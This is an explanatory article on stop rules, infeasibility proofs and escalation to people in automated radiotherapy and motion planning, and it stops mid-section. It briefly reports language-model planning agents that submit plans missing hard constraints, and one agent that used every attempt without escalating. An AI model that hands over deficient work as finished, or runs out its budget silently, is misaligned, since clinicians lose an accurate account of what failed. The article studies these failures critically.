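# Stop rules and escalation to humans in automated planning

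## What a stop rule is and where it acts in an automated planner

An automated planner is a program that searches for a plan that meets stated constraints. The plan may be a route for a car, a sequence of movements for a robot arm on a spacecraft, or a pattern of radiation for a cancer patient. Some planners use mathematical optimisation and others use a language model, but most work in cycles. They produce a candidate plan, check it against the constraints and, if it fails any of them, change something and try again. A stop rule specifies a condition under which the planner must stop and the action it then takes. Where a bad plan can injure someone, the most important action is escalation, in which the planner hands the case to a person and explains why it stopped.

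When a plan fails a check, the request may be infeasible, meaning that no plan could satisfy it, or the planner may have searched badly. The failed plan can look the same either way. Radiotherapy planning is a useful example of this problem because most of its constraints are numerical, so the size of a failure can be measured.

### Doses, targets and organs at risk

Radiotherapy treats tumours with high-energy radiation, usually from a machine that sends beams through the body from several directions. A physician outlines the tumour and a margin around it as the target, and nearby healthy structures as organs at risk, then sets a dose for the target and limits for the organs. A specialist called a dosimetrist then prepares the plan using planning software. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) describes how the dosimetrist sets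 objectives, runs the optimisation, reviews the result and makes adjustments until a physician and a medical physicist are satisfied. Each optimisation takes 5 to 30 minutes and the whole process typically takes three to seven days, according to *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (Maniscalco, Park and colleagues, 2026). Automated planners take over the dosimetrist's part.

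Dose is measured in grays (Gy). The entry *gray* in IUPAC's dictionary of chemical terms defines one gray as one joule of absorbed radiation energy per kilogram. The software divides the body into small cells called voxels and computes the dose in each. Planning then relies heavily on two summary figures, D99 and D0.1cc. D99 is the dose that 99% of the target reaches or exceeds. Sorting the target's voxels from lowest to highest dose and reading the value 1% of the way up gives this figure. A low D99 means the target has a cold spot, an area of low dose where tumour cells may survive. D0.1cc is the lowest dose within the most heavily irradiated 0.1 cubic centimetre of an organ. It matters for structures such as the spinal cord, where damage to a small part can disable the whole.

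*OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026), a benchmark that tests planning agents on head-and-neck cases, uses hard and soft goals. Hard goals are core constraints that a plan must meet to be used at all. Soft goals are preferences that a planner may trade against one another.

| Structure | Measure | Goal | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prescribed 70 Gy | D99 | at least 66.5 Gy | core constraint |
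| Whole body | maximum dose | at most 77 Gy | core constraint |
| Spinal cord | D0.1cc | at most 45 Gy | core constraint |
| Brainstem | D0.1cc | at most 50 Gy | core constraint |
| Lower jaw | D0.1cc | at most 73.5 Gy | core constraint |
| Parotid (salivary) glands | mean dose | at most 26 Gy | soft goal |
| Oesophagus, larynx | mean dose | at most 45 Gy | soft goal |

Clinicians decide which goals are core, and their choices differ. An Italian working group's *Technical guidelines for head and neck cancer IMRT* ranks the spinal cord limit of 44–45 Gy as primary and the mean parotid dose as secondary, but allows up to 46 Gy to the cord as a minor variation. The *TORCH-R trial protocol*, for rectal cancer, requires planners to give up target coverage whenever full coverage would push an organ over its limit. In OpenGray, coverage and organ limits are both hard, so the same conflict makes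 a request infeasible. A planner following the rectal protocol would reduce coverage instead and have nothing to escalate.

### The inner optimiser and the outer loop

Automated radiotherapy planners have two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is a numerical optimiser. It chooses the intensities *x* of thousands of narrow beamlets, from which the dose in every voxel follows by multiplication with a matrix, *d = Ax*. It looks for the intensities that make a weighted sum of penalties as small as possible. In OpenGray the penalty for a dose goal on one structure is typically

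$$\frac{p}{N}\sum_i (\text{violation in voxel } i)^2$$

where *N* is the number of voxels in the structure and the violation is the number of grays by which a voxel is too cold (in a target) or too hot (in an organ), or zero if it is neither. The factor *p* is the objective priority, a number from 0 to 1,000.

A made-up case shows what the priority does. Suppose that 20 of a target's 1,000 voxels get 3 Gy too little, and 4 of the spinal cord's 200 voxels are 2 Gy over their limit. With both priorities at 100, the penalties are 18 and 8, a total of 26. If the optimiser can correct the target's underdose by adding 1 Gy to each of the four cord voxels, the target's penalty falls to zero and the cord's rises to 18. The total is lower, so the optimiser makes the change, even though the cord was already over its limit. With the cord's priority at 1,000, the same change would raise the total from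 98 to 180, so the optimiser rejects it. Priorities therefore set how much the optimiser will worsen one violation to reduce another, but no priority turns a penalty into a limit that the optimiser cannot cross.

An outer loop therefore measures the finished dose against the clinical goals, changes the priorities or the dose levels, and runs the optimiser again. In *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the solver returns the best intensities *x\*(w)* for a given vector of weights *w*, and the outer loop, here a language model, picks the next *w*, twelve numbers between 0.25 and 4. The clinical criteria are not constraints in the solver's problem, so the outer loop can score them only after a solve. An earlier paper, *A bias‐free, automated planning tool for technique comparison in radiotherapy*, also separated the constraints that drive the optimiser from the objectives used to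 judge the plan, and noted that the two generally differ.

Outer loops differ in what they change. The rule-based script in OpenGray multiplies the priority of an unmet goal by three for an organ and by two for a target, up to the ceiling of 1,000. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the dose figures and the history of earlier rounds, then proposes new constraint values inside commercial planning software. In *Voxel-based automatic multi-criteria optimization for intensity modulated radiation therapy* (Mai, Kong and colleagues, 2018), the outer loop loosens soft constraints that the optimiser cannot satisfy, starting with the least important, and tightens those with room to spare, but it is not allowed to change hard constraints.

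An attempt is one full turn of the outer loop, from setting objectives to checking the result. Iterations are the small steps inside the optimiser. The planner's budget is the number of attempts or amount of time it is allowed; OpenGray allowed three attempts of up to 500 iterations each. A stop rule counts attempts, and each one takes time. In the system that Maniscalco and colleagues built, an attempt took 20 minutes on average, including five minutes for the language models' reasoning.

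### How a run ends

A run of the outer loop can end in four ways. The planner can return an acceptable plan, which is one that meets every core constraint. It can also submit a plan that leaves goals unmet, exhaust its budget without responding (a silent timeout), or escalate to a human.

Plans often miss some of their goals, which makes it harder to set a stop rule. Maniscalco and colleagues ran five attempts on every case and ended with 89.8% of the dose criteria met on average, compared with 85.2% for the clinic's own plans. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, only 20.5% of the best agent's plans met every applicable criterion on a list of ten, and 15% of the expert reference plans did. A stop rule that treated all ten as core would have rejected most of the experts' plans. But that list includes mean doses to the parotid, oesophagus and larynx, which are soft goals in OpenGray. On OpenGray's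 routine cases, a language-model agent met all the hard goals in 47 of 60 attempts. The comparison is loose, because OpenGray left out limits on beam complexity that make goals harder to reach. Still, it suggests that the list of core constraints has to be short for a halt to be meaningful.

Planners sometimes submit a plan that misses a core constraint. Nusrat and Thind gave four planning systems difficult requests for which the researchers had already stored a plan meeting every hard goal. When the systems that used a language model ran on the stronger of the two tested, all four systems submitted a plan every time, and 24% of those plans missed a hard goal. Planners can also time out silently. In four logged runs, the clinical planning agent SAGE used all ten attempts while one goal failed throughout, with no escalation on record.

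A stop rule can lead to two kinds of error. A false halt is a stop on a request that the planner could have completed within its budget. If the budget is ten attempts, stopping at the third is a false halt if the fifth would have succeeded, but not if success would have taken forty. A missed failure occurs when the planner continues with a request whose core constraints cannot be met, or submits as finished a plan that leaves one unmet. By this definition the deficient 24% are missed failures, though Nusrat and Thind scored them as correct decisions, reasoning that the requests were feasible and submission was the right course. Each of those plans listed its unmet goals, which makes the error easier to catch if somebody reads the list.

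Published planners often have a condition for stopping but do little when it is met. *An Iterative LLM Framework for SIBT utilizing RAG-based Adaptive Weight Optimization* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that tunes plans for brachytherapy, in which doctors implant radioactive seeds in the tumour. The loop ends after three rounds without improvement or ten in all, and the model then picks the best plan. The workflow has no step for referring a patient whose best plan is still inadequate. Similarly, the agent in RadOncGym ended its own search in 599 of 600 cases, usually well before its turns ran out, and the software then selected the plan with the smallest violation, however large that violation was.

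### Neighbouring mechanisms

An optimiser's convergence test is easy to confuse with a stop rule because both end a computation. OpenGray's optimiser stops when its relative progress falls below one part in ten thousand, or at 500 iterations. In the script's runs on the difficult but feasible requests, 37 of 58 optimisations hit the iteration limit. Nusrat and Thind tested whether this caused the missed goals by raising the limit to 2,000 and then 5,000. Nearly all the optimisations then converged, but the same six plans failed the same goals, and the D99 of the main target changed by no more than 0.02 Gy. The optimiser had solved the problem it was given, so the missed goals came from the script, which had set up the wrong problem.

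An inner halt can be a planned step rather than a failure. In *Algorithm for an automatic treatment planning system using a single‐arc VMAT*, which describes a method for prostate cancer, the template deliberately starts with a rectal goal that is too strict to achieve. The optimiser halts at once, the script resets the goal to 10% below the value achieved, and the optimisation starts again.

A kill switch lets a person halt a running system. It works only if someone is watching and recognises the trouble, and automated planning exists largely so that nobody has to watch. For example, the planner ECHO emails the dosimetrist when it has finished. *Automated clinical-criteria-driven optimal planning* covers its use in more than 6,000 patients.

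An approval gate holds back an action until a person agrees to it. Jafar and Jia would keep one even in a heavily automated workflow, with the physician responsible for final approval. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025), a medical physicist accepted each finished plan or sent it back. The gate comes after the search, so a reviewer who sees one plan may not learn that nine others failed on the same constraint. Reviewers also let weak plans through. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of one clinical trial in which 9.1% of patients received plans with an avoidable 10% increase in the risk of complications.

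Finally, abstention applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier abstains when it leaves an input unlabeled, typically because a confidence score is too low. This decision is made once per input, whereas a stop rule uses the measured result of each attempt so far and takes into account the resources another attempt would use.

### The argument in five premises

The case for giving a planner a stop rule that ends in escalation can be put as follows.

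1. After enough failures, another attempt is unlikely to succeed.
2. A planner without a way to stop does something worse than stopping.
3. The halted system is at least as safe as the running one.
4. The person who receives the case can do something the planner cannot.
5. The harm of missed failures outweighs the cost of false halts.

If all five hold, the planner should stop and escalate. None of them is true of every planner, and they fail in different places.

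There is some evidence of shrinking returns for premise 1. In RadOncGym, the average plan had 54% of its eventual improvement after one full optimisation and 88% after two. Allowing sixteen optimisations instead of three raised the mean improvement from 0.61 to 0.69 Gy and the time per case from 27 to 136 minutes. But a smaller average gain does not necessarily mean a small chance of success. The third optimisation still produced a new best plan in 65.5% of the cases that reached it, and a case just short of a limit may need only a small gain. Failures also don't always show that a request is impossible. The six plans that kept failing in OpenGray all had known solutions, so those failures were evidence only about how the script set objectives.

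Premise 2 is partly about design. A loop that can only try again or submit must eventually submit something deficient or run out of budget. A loop that can also edit its goals can instead loosen a limit that no clinician agreed to loosen. Mai and colleagues kept their loop from loosening hard constraints, and then had to cap the number of iterations for patients whose constraints were too tight.

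Premise 3 seems to hold in radiotherapy planning, since no beam is on while the software runs, but a halt can delay treatment. Maniscalco and colleagues cite a loss of local tumour control of about 8% per month of delay in head-and-neck cancer, while Jafar and Jia cite up to 12–14% per week. These figures differ too much for either to be relied on heavily alone, but both imply that a halted case can wait an afternoon and should not wait a fortnight. In online adaptive treatment, where staff revise the plan while the patient lies on the couch, the wait must be limited to minutes.

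The person in premise 4 adds authority. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of gastric cancer, the planning system sometimes found no feasible solution, and the remedy was to relax the constraints on the organs with the largest violations. A script could do that too, but a physician can decide that this patient should accept more dose to the bowel, or less to the edge of the tumour, and can answer for the decision. If the case goes to someone who can only rerun the planner, the premise fails and the halt achieves nothing.

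Premise 5 depends on rates as well as harms. Jafar and Jia report that in head-and-neck cancer, poor plans were associated with 20% lower two-year survival and a 24% higher rate of local or regional failure. These are only associations, and a stop rule would catch only the poor plans that violate a core constraint, so the figures indicate how bad a missed failure can be but not how many a rule would prevent. The case for a rule also depends on who bears the burden of a false halt. Suppose that one halt in twenty spares a patient a harmful plan. Few people would object to the rule if each of the other nineteen took an hour of a physicist's time, but it could do more harm than good if each delayed a patient's treatment by a week.

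## Telling an impossible request from a difficult one

One of the four SAGE runs that failed at all ten attempts was for a radiosurgery patient. The plan was allowed to give 12 Gy or more to at most 10 cubic centimetres of normal brain, but in every dose the software calculated, that volume was between 11.56 and 12.27 cubic centimetres. The request may have been infeasible because the target's size and position forced that much dose into the brain around it. Perhaps a good plan existed and ten attempts were too few to find it. Or the planner may have been faulty, and the log does contain a fault. Nusrat and Thind found that at the ninth attempt the language model abbreviated its list of seven objectives. Only the first objective reached the planning software, which calculated no dose for that attempt or the next. That doesn't explain the first eight failures, and nobody knows whether any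 plan could have met this patient's goals.

The three causes need different remedies. Someone has to change an infeasible request, whereas a hard one needs more time or a better search. A faulty planner needs repair, and until then it may fail on easy requests too. Faults are the easiest of the three to check for. An operator can confirm that each attempt produced a new dose, and can test the planner on a request with a known solution, which is how the badly chosen objectives in OpenGray were found.

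It is harder to show that a request is infeasible than that it is feasible. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) points out that a plan is its own certificate, since anyone can check it by carrying out its steps. A claim that no plan exists also covers the plans nobody has tried, so it has to be justified by the constraints.

### Adding up the constraints

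The simplest proofs use only addition. Suppose a point in a tumour needs at least 60 grays (Gy) in total, and receives *x*₁ from one beam and *x*₂ from another. The first beam crosses an organ that limits it to 20 Gy, and the second crosses one that limits it to 30 Gy.

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 60, \qquad x_1 \le 20, \qquad x_2 \le 30$$

The two limits add up to 50, so the total cannot reach the required 60. The planner can therefore stop before its first attempt.

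Farkas's lemma, published in 1902, guarantees that an argument of this kind exists whenever linear constraints conflict. Write every constraint with a "less than or equal to" sign and stack them as *Ax ≤ b*. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- some *x* satisfies *Ax ≤ b*;
- some *y ≥ 0* satisfies *Aᵀy = 0* and *bᵀy < 0*.

The vector *y* holds one multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results makes the unknowns cancel, and what remains is the false statement that zero is at most some negative number. In the example, the first constraint becomes −*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ −60, and the multipliers are all 1:

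$$(-x_1 - x_2) + x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; -60 + 20 + 30 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 0 \le -10$$

If such a *y* exists, then clearly no *x* can. The deeper half of the lemma is that a *y* exists whenever no *x* does. The vector *y* is therefore an infeasibility certificate, and checking it takes one matrix multiplication, however long the solver took to find it. Andersen (2011), in *How to use Farkas' lemma to say something important*, a technical report from the optimisation-software company MOSEK, recommends that users demand this certificate whenever a solver reports that a problem is infeasible.

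Andersen also warns against the common shortcut of blaming whichever constraints the solver's last point violates, because with modern algorithms that point is somewhat arbitrary. In the example, a solver might finish at (20, 40), which breaks only the second organ's limit, although the conflict involves all three constraints. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) suggests that when a radiotherapy request has no solution, the final beam intensities could still be a possible compromise, provided that none is negative. Both can be right, since a plan may be a tolerable compromise and still be a poor guide to which constraints conflict.

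Some solvers compute the certificate as they run. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) studies a method for quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. It gives conditions under which the numbers the solver already has when it gets stuck are the Farkas multipliers. Rounding error is a minor concern because real infeasibility is orders of magnitude larger. But a solver can prove a conflict only between limits given to it as constraints. OpenGray's optimiser receives dose goals as penalties, so it always has some best answer to return, and that answer does not prove whether the goals conflict.

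### Which constraints conflict, and by how much

A person who takes over a halted case needs to know which requirements conflict. The core of the conflict is usually called an *irreducible infeasible subset*. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) defines it as an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed. The three constraints above form such a set. Removing the 60 Gy requirement allows the solution (20, 30), removing the first organ's limit allows (30, 30), and removing the second organ's limit allows (20, 40).

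The multipliers help find these subsets, because a constraint whose multiplier is zero plays no part in the contradiction. If the example also had a limit of 45 Gy on *x*₂, the multipliers (1, 1, 1, 0) would still prove infeasibility without using the new limit. A theorem by Gleeson and Ryan makes the link exact for linear constraints. When every certificate is scaled so that *bᵀy* = −1, the certificates form a polyhedron, and the nonzero entries at each of its corners identify one irreducible infeasible subset. For the original three constraints, the polyhedron is the single point (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems* (Kellner, Pfetsch and Theobald, 2018) restates the theorem and partly extends it to nonlinear problems.

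A request can contain several separate conflicts, and one certificate may reveal only one of them. In Andersen's example, one variable must be at most 1 and at least 2, and another must be at most 1 and at least 10. A physician who resolves the first reported conflict may therefore get the case back because of the second.

The size of the conflict matters too. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the amounts by which someone loosens the three constraints:

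$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 60 - r_1, \qquad x_1 \le 20 + r_2, \qquad x_2 \le 30 + r_3$$

Adding the two limits again gives 60 − *r*₁ ≤ 50 + *r*₂ + *r*₃, so the total relaxation must be at least 10 Gy. Exactly 10 is enough, for instance if the tumour requirement drops to 50. Dropping it only to 55 would leave the old certificate valid, with −5 in place of −10, and would waste another run. The 10 Gy could come entirely from the tumour requirement or from either organ's limit, or be split among them. The arithmetic doesn't determine which option to choose, and the options have very different consequences for the patient.

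Censor, Ben-Israel and colleagues (2008) reported in *On linear infeasibility arising in intensity-modulated radiation therapy inverse planning* that the systems of inequalities used to plan this treatment, in which each beam varies in intensity across its width, are often infeasible. They proposed looking for an {α,β}-relaxation, a plan that violates at most α percent of the inequalities, each by at most β percent. Lowering one percentage can require raising the other. In the paper's example, lowering the tumour dose to 50 Gy violates one of the three inequalities by 17%, while spreading the violation evenly violates all three by about 9%. Large enough values of α and β always yield a plan for real cases, but the plan may be medically unacceptable.

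Finding an exact {α,β}-relaxation means choosing which inequalities to violate, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly. Integer programming can solve the problem in principle, but Censor and colleagues thought it might be impractical for problems of clinical size, especially as the problem has to be solved repeatedly during treatment. They instead solve an ordinary linear program for one pair of values, then raise the values and try again until a plan is acceptable or the method determines that there is none. An earlier abstract, *A Model for Handling Infeasibility Arising From IMRT Inverse Planning* (Xiao, Hadar and colleagues, 2006), describes tests of such a scheme, with preset maximum values at which the search ends. The scheme found an acceptable relaxed plan for all of the more than 200 randomly generated cases and for one clinical case. That is encouraging for finding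 compromises, but because no case was unsuccessful, the tests give little evidence of how well the method recognises a request that has no acceptable compromise.

### What a proof costs

Planners often infer that a request is infeasible from a long, unsuccessful search instead of proving it. Gorissen (2021), in *Guaranteed ε-optimal solutions with the linear optimizer ART3+O*, measured how often this inference was wrong for ART3+O, a radiotherapy optimiser whose inner routine corrects violated constraints one at a time. If no solution exists, the routine runs forever, so its designers capped it at 20 million iterations and treated any problem that reached the cap as infeasible. Of 77 clinical test cases from 11 patients, ART3+O wrongly declared 43 infeasible. With a cap 50 times higher, it still misjudged 13, and the typical run took 26 times as long.

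Gorissen's alternative runs the same routine on two problems in parallel, one to find a plan *x* and the other to find a certificate *y* that no plan exists. By Farkas's lemma, exactly one of the two exists. The new version found a feasible plan in all 77 cases, including the 13. It can also prove that a dose is unachievable, but the time this takes depends heavily on how close the request is to being possible. In a small case with 227 beamlets, the highest achievable minimum dose to the target was 32.71 Gy, and Gorissen's algorithm tested a series of requests around that value.

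| Minimum target dose requested | Achievable | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 31.26 Gy | yes | under 0.1 seconds |
| 32.60 Gy | yes | 0.1 seconds |
| 32.71 Gy | yes | 22 minutes |
| 32.77 Gy | no | 77 minutes |
| 32.82 Gy | no | 53 minutes |
| 34.38 Gy | no | 11 seconds |
| 37.51 Gy | no | 2 seconds |

Requests near the boundary between possible and impossible take the computer a long time, whichever side they fall on. In a larger case, with about two million constraints, 100 hours were not enough to prove that a maximum dose of 46.32 Gy to one structure was unachievable, even though the lowest achievable maximum was 50.8 Gy.

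Much of this delay comes from the algorithm. CPLEX, a commercial linear solver, found the optimum in 0.8 seconds for the small case and just under three and a half hours for the large one. Such solvers produce the multipliers needed for a certificate as a by-product. If a planner's constraints are linear, a solver may therefore be able to prove infeasibility overnight, and sometimes within seconds.

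### Dose-volume goals and a proof by counting

Many clinical goals, however, are not linear. A D99 goal lets 1% of the target's voxels fall short without specifying which ones. In a target of 1,000 voxels, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten exceptions. Each choice gives a separate linear problem, and the request is infeasible only if all of these problems are infeasible. *Sparsity constrained split feasibility for dose-volume constraints in inverse planning* (2017) explains that such goals introduce integers into the problem, and avoids the integers with a non-convex reformulation.

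In a non-convex problem, the average of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. For example, two plans might each give ten voxels 60 Gy and the rest 68 Gy, and both meet a D99 goal of 66.5 Gy. If they have no low-dose voxels in common, the average plan has twenty voxels at 64 Gy and fails. Acceptable plans can therefore lie in separate regions. An optimiser that improves its plan by small steps may stop at the best point nearby. It has no information about the other regions, so its failure does not prove that they contain no acceptable plan.

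One way round this is to replace each dose-volume goal with a stricter convex one. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Radiation Treatment Planning with Dose Constraints* (2018) does so in a case where 98% of the target must receive at least 66 Gy. When the planner also requires that no more than a fifth of the spinal cord receive over 20 Gy, the optimiser finds no feasible plan. Allowing some slack produces a plan in which 98% of the target receives at least about 63 Gy. But the infeasibility result applies to the stricter goals, and a plan could violate those while meeting the original ones. The final plan met the cord limit by a wide margin, which suggests that a smaller reduction in target dose might have been enough.

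A proof that is meant to cover every plan has to go in the opposite direction and make the problem easier. If even the easier version has no solution, the original has none either. Nusrat and Thind did this for OpenGray by counting voxels. Suppose that a target and an organ overlap in *O* voxels. The target must receive at least *c* grays in all but *m* of its voxels, the organ may receive more than *L* grays in at most *n* of its own, and *c* is greater than *L*. A shared voxel has only one dose. If the dose is at least *c*, it is above *L*, and the voxel uses up one of the organ's *n* exceptions. If it is below *c*, the voxel uses up one of the target's *m* exceptions. Every shared voxel uses at least one exception, and there are only *m + n* to go round, so no plan can meet both goals if

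$$O > m + n$$

In one OpenGray patient, the lower jaw shares 631 voxels with a target prescribed 56 Gy. The target's D99 must be at least 53.2 Gy, and the researchers lowered the jaw's D0.1cc limit to 47.7 Gy to create a conflict. The target goal allows at most 286 voxels below 53.2 Gy, which is about 1% of the target plus one voxel for rounding. At least 345 of the shared voxels must therefore receive 53.2 Gy or more. The jaw goal allows only three voxels above 47.7 Gy, including one for rounding, so no plan can meet both goals. This remains true even though the benchmark accepts doses within 0.05 Gy of a goal, because that tolerance only narrows the gap between the two doses from 5.5 to 5.4 Gy.

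A request that fails the test is impossible, but passing the test does not show that a plan exists. Because of the spare voxels, the test can miss a very slight conflict. More importantly, it treats the dose in each voxel as a free choice, when real beams pass through one voxel to reach another and the dose falls off gradually at the edge of a target. An organ that touches the target without overlapping it has *O* = 0, so the test finds no conflict, even if no arrangement of beams could spare that organ and treat the tumour.

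Leaving out the physics makes a proof of infeasibility robust, because adding the machine limits that OpenGray omits can only remove plans. Proofs of feasibility are less robust, because they rely on stored plans that a machine might be unable to deliver. For two patients, Nusrat and Thind found no plan that met every hard goal but also had no proof that such a plan was impossible, so they left those patients out of that part of the benchmark instead of labelling the requests infeasible.

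### Plans made of actions

Many planners outside radiotherapy choose a sequence of actions. A classical planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with required conditions and resulting effects. These problems are difficult because of the number of states. Fifty yes-or-no facts give about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many for a planner to check one by one.

A certificate avoids enumerating every reachable state by describing a set of states that contains the start, that no action leads out of, and that contains no goal state. Suppose a robot on a space station must open a locker, but the only tool that opens it is inside. The set is all states in which the locker is shut with the tool inside. The robot starts there. It cannot open the locker without the tool or take the tool without opening the locker, so it never leaves the set, whatever else it moves. A planner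 that doesn't identify this set could reach its search limit while still trying different arrangements of the other objects in the cabin.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) adds running cost to the description of each state. Its certificates can prove that no plan costs less than a given bound, which would suit a rover that could reach a rock, but not on its remaining charge. In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) modified a planner to produce certificates and wrote an independent program to check them. They found the extra work tolerable and the checking feasible in practice. However, Wang and Abdulaziz note that for most kinds of planning, the length of a certificate can grow exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most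 researchers believe they are not.

Wang and Abdulaziz study temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. In their running example, an agent with one free hand must mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The task is unsolvable if, for example, each match burns for less time than one repair takes. Their system translates the problem into a network of timed automata, simple machines with clocks. A fast program searches the network, and a separate, formally verified program checks the resulting certificate. The translation is complex enough to contain bugs, which could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem, so they also verified the translation using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

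In a hospital too, a certificate of infeasibility applies only to the request as the computer received it. If someone outlined the jaw too large or typed 47.7 when the physician meant 74.7, the conflict is real, but the remedy is to correct the outline or the number. A valid proof of infeasibility is a reason to stop searching, but a person still has to find out where the conflict came from.

For some planning problems, no general method of proof can exist. Hybrid systems combine continuous change with discrete switches, as when an insulin pump changes its delivery rate while the patient's blood sugar drifts. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that planning for them is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every problem in finite time. One existing approach solves a weaker version of the problem by looking only a limited distance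 ahead and accepting a small numerical error. The same work argues that even a correct certificate does little to help people understand why a problem has no solution. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes another line of research, which produces "excuses", or changes to the starting state that would make the task solvable. For the locker, an excuse would be a second tool left outside. It is the counterpart of a relaxation in radiotherapy, and gives the person on duty something to act on.

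### Robot arms and the limits of sampling

A motion planner looks for a path along which a robot can move without hitting anything. It usually works in configuration space, where each joint is one dimension and each posture is a point. Obstacles become forbidden regions of this space, often with complicated shapes. Most planners for arms with many joints sample postures at random, discard those that collide and connect the rest into a network of safe movements.

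A sampling-based planner will almost certainly find a path eventually if one exists, but it will keep sampling if none does. A million random samples have a 37% chance of missing a gap that takes up a millionth of the space, so a planner that has found no path may just have missed the gap. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) therefore conclude in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* that "a timeout is not a guarantee of infeasibility". Their algorithm tests for infeasibility by dividing the space into a grid and filling in colliding postures until the obstacles cut the start off from the goal.

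The proof in these problems is a wall. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define it as a closed surface that lies entirely inside the forbidden region and has the start on one side and the goal on the other. Every path would have to cross the surface, and crossing it means a collision. Their program builds the wall while an ordinary sampling planner looks for a path:

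1. It sorts the sampled postures into those that the planner can connect to the start (or goal) and all the others.
2. It trains a classifier to separate the two groups, and takes the boundary between them as a candidate wall.
3. It divides the wall into small pieces and checks them for collisions.
4. If some points on the wall are free of collisions, it passes them to the planner, which may find a path through the hole, and then trains the classifier again.

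Given enough time, the combination returns either a path or a proof that no path exists. It took just under a minute on average on two scenes with six-joint arms, and 8 and 22 seconds on two scenes with five-joint arms. Such proofs were previously impractical for six joints, so a robot planner that has a minute can now sometimes prove that a request is impossible instead of guessing.

Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace the boundaries of the obstacles directly, so their program can identify the objects that block the way. In one scene, an arm starts beneath a table and has to reach a point above it, and the program identifies the table as the cause. In a simpler scene with a two-joint arm, it identifies two round obstacles, and removing either one opens a path. The identified objects are the geometric equivalent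 of an irreducible infeasible subset, although the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of objects to remove. The program took 3 to 7 seconds with four-joint arms and between 80 seconds and four and a half minutes with five-joint arms. With six joints, it ran out of memory.

These certificates are weaker than a Farkas certificate because they depend on the resolution of the tracing. If the pieces are too large, the program can miss a thin obstacle. It can also close a narrow gap that the robot could have used, and then report a feasible request as infeasible. Rath and colleagues show this second error occurring with pieces three times larger than their usual setting. They offer a rule of thumb for the largest safe size but have not yet formally proved it. In the table scene, their usual setting was only just below that limit.

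Their experiments also don't show how often such errors occur, because they tested only scenes they believed to be infeasible. They ran a sampling planner on each scene for 30 minutes and took its failure to find a path as strong evidence that none existed.

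## How many failed attempts justify a halt

A planner that cannot prove a request infeasible has to decide when to stop based on its failed attempts. According to premise 1, another attempt is unlikely to succeed after enough failures. How many failures are enough depends on how much requests differ in difficulty and on the resources that an attempt and an escalation each require.

### What a run of failures shows

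Let π be the share of incoming requests that are infeasible, and *p* the chance that one attempt succeeds on a feasible request. An infeasible request always fails. A feasible one fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if every attempt has the same chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a request is infeasible after *n* failures is then

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-p)^n}$$

With π = 0.05 and *p* = 0.6, the probability that no attempt can succeed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.064), or 45%, after three failures. It rises to 84% after five failures and 99.8% after ten.

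The weak point is the assumption that all feasible requests are equally easy. Suppose instead that *p* differs from request to request and follows a Beta(0.6, 0.4) distribution, which has the same mean of 0.6 but piles up at both ends. About 30% of feasible requests then succeed more than nine times in ten, and about 13% succeed less than once in ten. The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the formula gives way to its average over all feasible requests:

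$$\frac{0.4}{1}\times\frac{1.4}{2}\times\frac{2.4}{3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n-0.6}{n}$$

For three failures this is 0.224 instead of 0.064, and the probability of infeasibility is only 19%, rising to 24% after five failures and 32% after ten.

| Failures so far | Infeasible (same *p*) | Next attempt succeeds (same *p*) | Infeasible (*p* varies) | Next attempt succeeds (*p* varies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
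| 0 | 5% | 57% | 5% | 57% |
| 1 | 12% | 53% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 45% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| 4 | 67% | 20% | 22% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 84% | 9.8% | 24% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 93% | 4.3% | 26% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 32% | 3.7% |

Premise 1 holds in both cases, since the chance of success keeps falling. In the first case it falls because the request is probably impossible. In the second, the request is probably feasible but very hard for this planner.

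### Why failures on one request are not independent evidence

Nobody knows the value of *p* for a particular request, and each failure is a sign that it is low. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives a simple example in which half of all tasks succeed nine times in ten and the other half once in ten. The first attempt succeeds half the time. But 90% of the tasks that fail it are hard ones, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. In general, if the tasks still unsolved have an average success chance μ and a variance *V*, one more failure lowers the average to

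$$\mu - \frac{V}{1-\mu}$$

For the Beta distribution above, μ is 0.6 and *V* is 0.12, so one failure halves the average to 0.3. If all tasks were equally hard, *V* would be zero and a failure would not change the average.

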